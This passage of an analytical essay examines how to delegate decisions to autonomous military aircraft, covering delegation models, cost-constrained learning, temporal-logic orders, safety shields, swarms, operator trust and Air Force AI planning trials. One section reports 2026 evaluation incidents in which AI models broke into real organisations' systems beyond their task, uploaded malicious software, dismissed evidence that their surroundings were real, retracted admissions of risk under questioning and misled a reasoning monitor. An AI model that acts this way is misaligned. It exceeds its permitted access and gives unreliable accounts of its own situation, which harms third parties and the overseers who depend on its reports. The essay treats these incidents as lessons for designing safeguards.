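| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.0100 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

When the error b is 0.1, aircraft given a free hand are off by 4 minutes, compared with a typical 11.5 minutes under the fixed order and 3.7 under the cap. Most of the gain comes from letting the aircraft use what they find, and the cap adds little. The fixed order is better than a free hand once b exceeds about 0.29, but the best cap is better than either until b reaches 0.5, where it becomes the same as the fixed order. A commander who considered only a free hand or a fixed order would therefore choose the fixed order in some cases where a cap would be better.

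*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that linking two decisions keeps some discretion worthwhile, however large the bias in the agent's objective. Suppose an aircraft must decide how long to watch each of two suspected radars, and its objective makes it stay too long at both by the same amount. If the commander fixes only the total time, the aircraft cannot lengthen one stay without shortening the other, so the shared error cancels out. When the two ideal times are independent and evenly spread, fixing only the total loses half as much as fixing both times separately.

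### When nobody knows the error

In the economic model, b reflects a conflict of interest, such as a manager's wish for a bigger budget. A machine has no such interest, so its b is an error people made in turning a purpose into an objective. If people knew the error was always 0.1, an engineer could subtract 0.1. The cap matters for machines because people usually do not know the error, and because it changes with the situation. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, likewise criticize the classic models for assuming a known bias.

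A cap still helps a commander who misjudges the error. If the commander expects an error of 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but the objective is perfect, the cap loses only 0.0003. If the error is 0.3, the loss is 0.063, compared with 0.090 without a cap. If the error is 0.1 in an unknown direction, a range from 0.1 to 0.9 loses 0.0087 in either case. This favours the supporters of explicit tasks, since bounds add little loss when the objective is right and prevent more the further it is off.

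But the result depends on every situation being equally likely. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, suppose that the commander doesn't know how likely each situation is and judges a rule by its worst case. In that case, no fixed set of permitted actions beats letting the system choose freely as long as b is at most 1/2. Any rule that responds to the situation at all will sometimes permit the action the system wrongly prefers, and the commander then suffers the full error. The best rule offers a default action, forbids small departures from it, and sometimes adds a range of larger departures whose ends are drawn at random. This rule is still the best if the commander knows only the largest possible error, even if the error varies with the situation.

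By their formula, this rule cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when b is 0.5, but by only about 0.01 per cent when b is 0.1. A commander would also struggle to justify setting a weapon's limits at random. So for moderate errors, a commander who cares about the worst case gains almost nothing from restricting this kind of choice, and would do better to reduce the error.

Errors that appear only in rare situations are more dangerous. An objective to disable radars may match the commander's wishes 999 times in 1,000 and fail completely when a radar is parked beside a clinic. The average error is tiny, and a limit on time or on the number of engagements would still allow the attack. A limit prevents such an error only if it happens to rule out the wrong action.

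Herrmann and colleagues prove that a commander can rationally let a machine make every decision only if the commander expects to agree with its preferences after learning its beliefs and values. Delegating a particular decision requires much less. Suppose a classifier gives every real radar a 60 per cent chance of being real and every decoy 40 per cent, far from the true chances of 100 and 0. A commander who would otherwise assume 50 per cent for every object still never does worse by letting the classifier decide whether a photograph is worth the fuel. But it would be foolish to let the same classifier decide how much certainty an attack requires.

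A more capable machine faces different decisions from the ones its commander would have faced. Eight aircraft that can search a whole province will meet situations that a patrol on one road never would, so a record of good choices on the road is weak evidence of good choices in those situations.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) examines how limits on an AI's discretion can bound the risk when the designer does not know whether the AI's goal is to help or to do harm. That assumption fits a system an enemy has tampered with better than one whose designers made an honest mistake.

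### Limits on the average and limits on every run

The model with a single number leaves out the fact that a mission is a long series of choices. Engineers often describe one as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and may incur a cost. Over the whole mission, the system should

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d.

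In the armed search, the reward might count radars disabled and the cost might count civilian vehicles hit. A constraint on the expected cost limits only the average across missions. A limit of 0.05 vehicles per mission allows the aircraft to hit one vehicle in every 20 missions, or 20 vehicles in one mission out of 400. Likewise, a limit of four expected engagements per mission would allow eight on half the missions and none on the rest.

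Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard training methods on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per run. In the worst tenth of 100 runs, costs averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the trained systems also exceeded the limit on average, so part of the problem was poor training. But one method met the limit comfortably on average, at 19, even though its worst runs averaged 139.

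Stricter limits did not solve the problem. On a course dense with hazards, the systems almost stopped doing the task before their worst runs became safe. But on simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods stayed safe and kept their reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on whether runs that are both safe and productive are common enough for the system to produce them reliably. This finding is discouraging for a search over roads full of civilian traffic, although it comes from simple simulations.

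Part of the reason is the usual training method, which penalizes harm and increases the penalty whenever the average harm is too high. During training, enough reward can therefore still outweigh a harm, so the limit works like the weighted priorities that supporters of explicit tasks distrust.

A rule that must hold on every run needs a different mathematical form from one that must hold only on average. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any moment, which suits a rule that the system must never enter a certain region. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the total budget but turns what remains into a limit on each action, and checks each action before the system carries it out. A commander who says "no more than four engagements" almost certainly means on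 every run, so the person encoding the order must not turn it into a limit on the average.

### Rules that must hold throughout a mission

Temporal logic can express such rules exactly, with G for "at every moment" and F for "at some moment". Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", which becomes

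F(street 5) ∧ G(¬parking lot 2),

where ¬ means "not". Given an accurate model of the robot, engineers can compute a controller under which every run from the stated starting points satisfies the formula.

This precision also exposes choices that ordinary speech leaves open. Suppose the commander says "do not engage until two aircraft have confirmed the radar". The logic has two versions of "until":

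¬engage U confirmed

¬engage W confirmed

The version with U also requires the confirmation to happen at some point. If the area contains no radars, aircraft that never fire still violate the order, and a planner might keep them searching for something to confirm. The version with W allows the mission to end without a confirmation or an engagement, which is surely what the commander meant. If a translator picks the wrong operator, the formula is still valid but expresses a different order.

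Ordinary grammar causes similar trouble. "Search sector 4 and sector 5 within ten minutes" could apply the ten-minute limit to both sectors or only to sector 5. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) warns that a translator that ignores this kind of ambiguity may miss the intended requirement. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a planner given the wrong formula will optimise for the wrong task.

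Schön and colleagues built a translator small enough to run on a robot without a network connection. It works through a fixed set of questions about an instruction, such as whether there is a place to avoid, and assembles the formula from the answers. Every formula it produces is valid, and on a new test for a mine rover it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best comparable language model. But their problem statement rules out asking the user for clarification. There is usually time to ask before activation, and a commander who sees both readings of "until" in plain words can choose between them.

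### What the system believes and what is true

Even a correct formula contains terms such as "inside the area" and "confirmed radar", and the system has to work out from its sensors whether they apply. It therefore enforces the rule according to its belief, which in this field means the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world. If its navigation signal is false, for instance, an aircraft can leave its area while its software records no violation.

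A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models the true state separately from what the system observes. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use a POMDP to build a shield, which is software that blocks any action that might break a safety rule. Their shield allows for uncertainty about how often the sensors are wrong.

Their worked example fits the radar search. Suppose an aircraft puts the chance that a vehicle is a radar at 40 to 60 per cent, and its software then labels the vehicle "radar". Tests suggest that the software gives this label to 70 to 90 per cent of radars and to 20 to 40 per cent of lorries. In the least favourable combination, the chance that the vehicle really is a radar is

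(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54 per cent,

and in the most favourable it is about 87 per cent. Software that used the middle of each range would calculate 73 per cent. If the orders require 60 per cent before an aircraft marks a vehicle as confirmed, that software would mark it, while the shield would use the lowest figure and refuse. An attack would need a far higher threshold, but the same choice between the middle and the lowest figure would arise.

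In four simulated case studies, the shield and its variants made systems safer than earlier methods. However, the version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and the faster version lacks the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if the true error rates lie within the ranges found in testing. If dust or a new type of lorry pushes the rates outside those ranges, the shield can approve an unsafe action with no sign that anything is wrong.

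A commander could demand certainty instead. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) counts a plan as successful only if, given the system's belief, it reaches the goal with probability 1 and an unsafe state with probability 0. Where any vehicle might be carrying civilians, no plan that includes an attack can meet this standard. The critics who want human control would agree with that result, although a person looking at the same blurred image would not be certain either.

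### Eight aircraft with eight partial views

The difficulty grows when several machines have the same objective but cannot share what they see. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) describes members of such a team as "differently imperfectly informed". The planner must consider in advance what each member might learn and what it might infer about what the others have learned.

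Suppose two aircraft are out of contact and both detect the same radar. Each may reasonably leave its sector to follow it, leaving both sectors unsearched. If each stays put because it predicts that the other will follow, they may lose the radar. Both failures can happen even when the aircraft have the right objective and good data. Germany's normal-tacticians worried about the same problem when they insisted on common formations, and here too the remedy is a rule agreed beforehand, for instance that only the aircraft responsible for the radar's sector follows it.

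The best set of rules is extremely hard to find. Suppose each aircraft makes five decisions, chooses among three actions each time, and gets one yes-or-no observation between decisions. It could face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different observation histories, so one aircraft has 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, possible plans. Eight aircraft have around 10¹¹⁸ combinations of plans. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the general problem is complete for the class NEXP even for a team of two, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

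Planners can still find good approximate rules, and small or well-structured problems may be easy. But a commander cannot assume that a group given the right objective will act on it as a single well-informed subordinate would. An approximate plan may serve the objective well in most situations and badly in a few that nobody examined.

### AI agents that pursued the task too far

The formal models show how an encoded objective can go wrong, and in several incidents in 2026, AI agents pursued their stated tasks in ways nobody had intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude, the company's AI model, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. It also noted OpenAI's report, nine days earlier, that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment.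 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which a model took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In each case a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to touch. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no one intervened.

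In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and fifteen outside computers installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and treated signs of the real internet as evidence that the simulation was elaborate. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

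To test whether this apparent belief drove the behaviour, the company replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Signs that the system was real made the model much more likely to write that it might be real, but did not significantly change how often the model went ahead. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

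The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional one. It attacked much less often in replays with hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model tested its surroundings, wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet, and stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

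Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they did. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. The company is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models took such action only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

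These were language models in software exercises, with their usual safeguards switched off, so the rates don't predict how a military aircraft would behave. Still, the failures are relevant to all three views. The models had an objective but lacked most of what surrounds it in a military order, such as limits on whom to affect. A supporter of command by intent can fairly object that nobody had given them a proper statement of intent, and a supporter of explicit tasks can point to the missing list of permitted systems. The test did have one firm bound, the absence of an internet connection, but it failed without anyone noticing. Operators therefore need to check at activation that each bound works, as well as that the orders mention it.

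The company also tested limits stated in words. A reminder to touch only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. A sentence in a model's instructions is thus a much weaker constraint than a counter or a boundary that separate software enforces. For aircraft that fly for 40 minutes after their last contact, the commander should put as many limits as possible outside the model that pursues the objective.

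### When local information contradicts the orders

Every order rests on assumptions, and a system with no communications link may be the first to detect that one of them is false. In the armed search, the commander may have assumed that a stretch of the area was empty, while the aircraft detect a line of cars there. If the aircraft act on the order's assumption despite what they detect, they repeat the mistake of the models that had been told there was no internet. If they rely completely on their sensors, an enemy can steer them with decoys and false signals.

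The aircraft could weigh the two possibilities. Suppose that continuing is worth G if the order's assumption holds and does harm H if it does not, and that the assumption is false with probability p. Continuing is worthwhile only if

p < G / (G + H).

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the gain is good, the aircraft should stop when the probability of harm is above 1/21 (just under 5 per cent).

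A fallback that depends on the system's own estimate of p may fail exactly when the system is heavily committed to its task. When a researcher asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5 per cent. When the researcher then asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. In over half of the cases in which it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission when challenged, and it stopped or did less in only 7 per cent. People should define the triggers in terms of sensor readings before activation, and software separate from the planner should check them. Even a separate check can fail if it relies on the planner's account. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated.

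A sensible general rule is that contradictory information may take permissions away from an armed system but never add any. If the orders call a vehicle a target and the sensors suggest it is an ambulance, the aircraft hold fire. If the orders exclude a building and the sensors suggest it hides a radar, they also hold fire. For the radar search, the commander might choose these fallbacks:

| What the orders assume | What the aircraft detect | Unarmed version | Armed version |
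|---|---|---|---|
| No civilians in part of the area | People or cars there | Keep searching and record them | No engagements in that part for the rest of the flight |
| The navigation signal is reliable | Landmarks in the wrong places | Return to base by the backup method | Stop engaging and return the same way |
| The radars are inside the area | Signals only from outside it | Record the direction and continue inside | The same |
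| The evening crossing will take place | A recognised signal cancelling it | Finish the search if fuel allows | Stop engaging and return to base |

An enemy who learns the rule can exploit it, for example by parking civilian cars beside every radar. The commander then loses the strike, and perhaps the crossing, but faking a contradiction still cannot trick the aircraft into attacking something the orders excluded. The default and gap in the rule by He and colleagues also help protect against an objective that overvalues action. If the aircraft may leave the default only for a substantially different course that the commander has approved, they cannot drift from it in small steps that each seem harmless.

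While the system has a link to its commander, asking is better than any of these. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests training agents to be uncertain about what their principal wants, because this makes them more likely to seek clarification. Without a link, that uncertainty can only make the system hold or stop, so designers have to make ending the mission early an available action, and the objective must not score it as worse than doing harm. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

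The casualty evacuation needs a different fallback, because stopping could kill the soldier. If the map shows a bridge and the sensors show only a river, the orders should let the vehicle look for another crossing within limits the commander has already approved.

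## Whether operators can foresee what they have authorised

All three views of delegation assume that the people giving orders can at least partly foresee what the system will do. A commander who gives a machine an intent must know roughly how the machine will interpret it. One who sets explicit tasks and bounds must understand their combined effect, and an operator who approves each attack must understand what the system will do once it is approved.

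Most experiments on operators measure how fast people work, how good their decisions are, how hard the work feels or how much they trust the machine. These measures don't show whether operators can foresee what the system will do, since someone could work quickly and calmly and still predict most of it wrongly. To test foresight in the radar search, a researcher would ask the operator before activation where the eight aircraft will be after 20 minutes, which vehicles the aircraft will treat as radars and what would make them turn back, then compare the answers with the flight.

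### Calling plays

In Miller's playbook interface, an operator picks a named play and the software fills in the details. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), including Miller, reported its first substantial tests in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. Participants directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opposing robots. They could call plays, steer the robots by setting points on a map, or do both.

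In the first of three experiments, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, and the delegation interface helped people win more often and finish sooner. In the second, people did best when they could mix plays with manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the orders could be and whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight.

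This result gives some support to the case for explicit tasks, because a play is a task with known contents. But the benefit disappeared at eight robots, perhaps because choosing how to delegate also takes attention, and this counts against the hope that a better interface will let one person direct a large group. Participants also did not have to predict their robots' movements to win the game, and an opponent with two postures is far easier to prepare for than an enemy trying to deceive the aircraft.

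*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on people working with robot swarms, also reports that some operators constrain the automation closely and lose time, while others constrain it loosely and find that it behaves in ways they did not intend. Two operators given the same commander's order could therefore send out swarms that behave quite differently.

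### Showing the plan, the reasons and the doubts

An operator might foresee more if the system displayed what it was about to do and why. Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory developed a model of what such a display should contain, called the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe the model's three levels, which would look something like this for the radar search:

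| Level | What the operator sees | In the radar search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's actions and plans | Eight search lanes and the order of the sectors |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Sector 4 comes first because its roads can carry heavy vehicles |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts | The flight should cover about 80 per cent of the area |

The laboratory and its partners tested the model on software for defending a coastal base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The operator responds to suspicious activity with a play, and a planner picks the vehicles and routes. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and others, each participant worked through 24 simulated missions, eight at level 1, eight at levels 1 and 2, and eight at all three levels. The planner offered two plans and recommended one. Alerts during the mission supported the recommended plan 63 per cent of the time, so a participant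 who always chose it would have been right in about five missions out of eight.

Participants made better choices as the display showed more information. When they could see the reasons, they were less likely to accept bad advice (*misuse*) or reject good advice (*disuse*). They also trusted the planner more when the display showed all three levels. The extra information did not slow them down or add to their workload, although it had in earlier research.

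The third level in that experiment combined predictions with information about how uncertain they were. Stowers and others separated the two in a follow-up and found that showing uncertainty further improved operators' choices. The improvement was clearest when the recommended plan was the wrong one and the operator had to reject it. Trust ratings did not rise significantly, but this matters less than the improvement in choices.

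The results were more mixed for a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Soldiers trusted the robot more when they could see its reasons. Seeing its predictions improved both trust and situation awareness, but information about uncertainty did not help. In a convoy simulation, short explanations reduced misuse, but unnecessary detail worsened performance. Barnes and colleagues concluded that researchers still had to work out when displaying uncertainty helps.

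This evidence supports the case for human control over each use of force more than it supports the other views, since it suggests that an approval can be more than a reflex if the operator sees why the system recommends an attack. It also supports the read-back in the casualty evacuation. But participants in the base-defence experiments only had to choose between two plans on a simplified screen. The improvement in situation awareness with the squad robot comes closer to foresight, but the machine made the predictions. An operator who reads "80 per cent" learns the system's forecast and will be misled if it is wrong.

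These planners also predate language models. Their designers decided what would appear under "reasons", and could make it match what the planner calculated. A language model writes its own reasons, and, as the Mythos 5 incident showed, those reasons may be a poor guide to what it will do.

Aircraft that lose their link will make many choices that the operator's display cannot show as they happen. A useful display would therefore show the alternatives in advance as well as the plan, such as what the aircraft will do if sector 4 is empty or if two of them find the same radar.

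### How many machines one person can direct

Engineers use the term *fan-out* for the number of similar robots that one person can handle efficiently at the same time. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, describe it as the inverse of the share of the operator's time that each robot demands. Suppose each aircraft needs 15 seconds of attention and can then be left alone for 105 seconds. Its share of the operator's time is

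15 / (15 + 105) = 1/8,

so the fan-out is eight, and one person can just manage the whole group.

Now suppose the aircraft reach an area full of unfamiliar vehicles. Each aircraft needs 30 seconds of attention and can then be left for only 30 seconds, so its share of an operator's time rises to 1/2 and the fan-out drops to two. The same group now needs four operators. Four are enough only if the aircraft need help one after another. If three need it at once, the third waits a minute. Barnes and colleagues likewise object that such figures are useful only if people can schedule their attention, and that combat is usually too volatile for that.

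Adding operators does not improve performance in simple proportion to their number. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, reports an experiment in which several people supervised a set of independent robots. The task and the environment limited what the team could achieve, and the operators' performance correlated with how much they specialised. The operators may also have had spare capacity that appeared only when they coordinated.

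Another solution is to put software between the operator and the machines. The Army Research Laboratory's RoboLeader program supervises several vehicles, suggests changes when something unexpected happens, and reports to one person. The operator then monitors one program instead of eight vehicles. But the operator sees the group through RoboLeader's summary, and has to predict both how RoboLeader will direct the vehicles and how they will respond.

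DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took this much further in a programme called OFFSET, which aimed to let small infantry units direct up to 250 small drones and ground robots in cities. At its last field trial, in November 2021, one operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to Raytheon, one of the contractors. If that operator had divided their attention equally over a 40-minute flight, each drone would have received 15 seconds. Operators in the programme instead assigned tactics to groups. The trial is evidence that one person can set a very large group in motion, which supports the case for both command by intent and plays. It also shows how much a requirement to approve each action would change this way of working. But the number of drones doesn't indicate whether the operator knew where they would go.

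### Why swarms are hard to predict

A swarm is a group of machines that organises itself without a central controller. Each member follows rules about its immediate surroundings, and the group's behaviour emerges from how the members interact. Eight aircraft form 28 pairs that could influence each other, 100 form 4,950, and 250 form 31,125.

A large swarm can still be predictable. Hussein and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 robots moved away from obstacles and from each other, and so spread through the whole environment. An operator who knew this rule could foresee good coverage, though probably not where any particular robot would end up. Robots that drift too close together move apart again, which corrects small differences.

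Rules that make machines follow each other can send the whole group after one target. Suppose each of eight aircraft leaves its sector to chase a moving radar once enough of the others have done so, and the less fuel it has, the more aircraft it waits for. If the first waits for none, the second for one, the third for two, and so on, then once the first leaves, the others follow in turn until all eight are chasing the same radar and none is searching the rest of the area.

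Now suppose the second aircraft has met a headwind and burned a little more fuel, so it waits for two others to leave instead of one. The first aircraft leaves, but no aircraft is waiting for exactly one, so the other seven stay. Every aircraft follows its rule in both cases, and the only difference is the extra fuel one of them burned. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and an almost identical crowd does not.

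An operator could know these rules thoroughly and still be unable to predict what the aircraft will do, because that depends on their fuel levels and on which of them are within radio range at the time. Simulation would show that both outcomes are possible and roughly how likely each is, but not which one to expect on a particular flight. An operator who finds this unacceptable can use the simpler rule that only a sector's own aircraft follows a radar there. The group would lose some flexibility, but the operator could say in advance that seven of the eight aircraft will keep searching.

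Watching the swarm only partly solves the problem, because an operator may not notice a mass departure until it is well under way. Intervening too soon can also do harm, since a swarm may need time to settle after the last command. Hussein and colleagues include this effect, known as neglect benevolence, among the factors that shape how people interact with swarms.

The need for foresight favours fixed bounds more than the other approaches. The operator in the example can't foresee whether one aircraft or eight will chase the radar, but can foresee that all of them will stay inside the area and land within their time limit, provided navigation works. Command by intent makes foresight harder, because a commander who knows how each aircraft interprets the purpose still does not know what eight of them will do together. The human-control view depends less on this kind of foresight, because an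 operator who approves each attack can judge the vehicle on the screen without having predicted how the aircraft got there.

### Too much trust and too little

People who cannot predict a system have to decide how far to rely on it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust automated advice more than its reliability justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject such advice despite evidence that it works.

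Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on this in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents. Respondents had to identify aircraft with a decision aid, which the survey described as either a human or an AI, and as more or less competent.

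Respondents with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with shallow knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the aid was said to be.

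The finding is a concern for armed forces that plan to give operators a short course on a new system, because the course could leave them with the level of knowledge at which over-reliance is worst. It doesn't prove that this would happen, since respondents already had their knowledge of AI before the survey, and people who know more about AI differ from others in many ways. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for military operators because junior personnel would do this kind of identification and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. That seems optimistic for crews who have trained for months on one weapon. Respondents also didn't have to worry about killing a friendly pilot.

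Hussein and colleagues point out that people are less likely to notice a failure when automation has worked at a constant level of reliability. High workload and fatigue can make this complacency worse. This weakens the case for giving the operator a veto, because operators are least likely to question a system's next choice when it has chosen correctly on its last 50 flights.

In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko, of the U.S. Army War College, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examine the common assumption that junior personnel, including cadets training to be officers, will readily trust AI in future wars. The study followed an argument by Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who expected machines to end up directing soldiers in many human-machine teams, rather than the reverse. According to the War College's podcast *Conversations on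 Strategy*, that argument comes from their article "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs".

Lushenko also surveyed more senior officers, at the Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. Each read a scenario about a hypothetical war in which American forces use a new AI-enhanced technology. As he explains at Brookings, he randomly varied nine attributes of the scenario, covering how forces use the technology, with what results and under what oversight, to isolate what raises or lowers trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) applies the same kind of experiment to strategic decisions.

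Such surveys are useful to anyone who wants soldiers to accept a system, and their respondents resemble real commanders much more than a sample of the public does. But they record stated attitudes to hypothetical weapons, and trusting a weapon is different from being able to predict its behaviour. An officer may trust a weapon because a general oversees it, with no idea what it would do on finding a radar next to a clinic, or may distrust a weapon whose behaviour is easy to predict.

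### The Patriot shootings

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootings to a cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures. Errors in the automated tracking and in the system for telling friend from foe started the cascade, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings let it continue.

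A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado showed how several ordinary decisions combined. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for recognising such missiles were broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had trained mainly on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Their battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so they could not easily check the track against the wider air picture. They believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence.

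People had authorised a target profile without foreseeing that a friendly aircraft could match it. The accident is therefore evidence against relying on a profile to limit what a system attacks, and for fitting the profile to the place and the enemy. It is at least as much of a problem for supporters of human control, because the crew at the console could have held fire. They had about a minute to decide and a screen that classified the aircraft as a missile, so they had little basis for disagreeing. The accident is more relevant to combat than any laboratory game because it involved real crews under real threat. But a single accident cannot show how often crews overrule a mistaken classification, because the cases in which they did so did not end in accidents.

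### Working with AI planners

The U.S. Air Force has recently run the most realistic experiments on planning with AI. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, bring battle managers and software companies together in Las Vegas, usually for two weeks at a time. The teams build tools for part of command work, then compare how people perform with and without them.

| Experiment | Task for the software | Speed | Quality |
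|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer 2025 | Speed up battle-management decisions | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy similar to people's overall, but some plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan complete courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of people's |
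| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and plan, using three linked tools | Five or six tasks in the time of one | Analysis continued after the event |

The DASH-2 figures come from two accounts that seem to conflict. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both could be true, because people's plans also contain mistakes. Claude described the software's errors as subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, and operators are most likely to miss errors of this kind.

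Errors are harder to catch when software produces many solutions. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An operator who tried to check all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. Other software would have to narrow the list, and the operator would then be relying on that software too.

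The DASH-3 result also needs context, which Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants stressful problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a disabled ship, and an hour to solve them. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its program could use them. Planning courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

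Even so, 97 per cent against 48 is a large difference, and it weakens the assumption that a person's plan is the safe one. It helps the case for giving software latitude in planning, provided people can tell which plans belong to the other 3 per cent. If an operator receives ten plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is not viable is

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26 per cent.

An operator who has seen 30 good plans in a row is poorly prepared to find it.

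In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account of DASH-3, Henley reports that operators' trust grew. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to treat the output as roughly "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. This trust was healthy because she expected to correct the plans, but it may not stay healthy as the tools improve and corrections become rare.

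The later experiments added findings on speed and workload. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that at MASH in May 2026, a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task could complete five or six in that time with the tools. At another DASH in July, researchers analysed data on operators' workload, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. In ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the laboratory's lead for the experiments says that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. The published results do not include a test of whether operators could predict what the tools would recommend. The experiments did not need one, because a person reviews each plan before anyone acts on it, but aircraft that replan after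 losing their link would need such a test.

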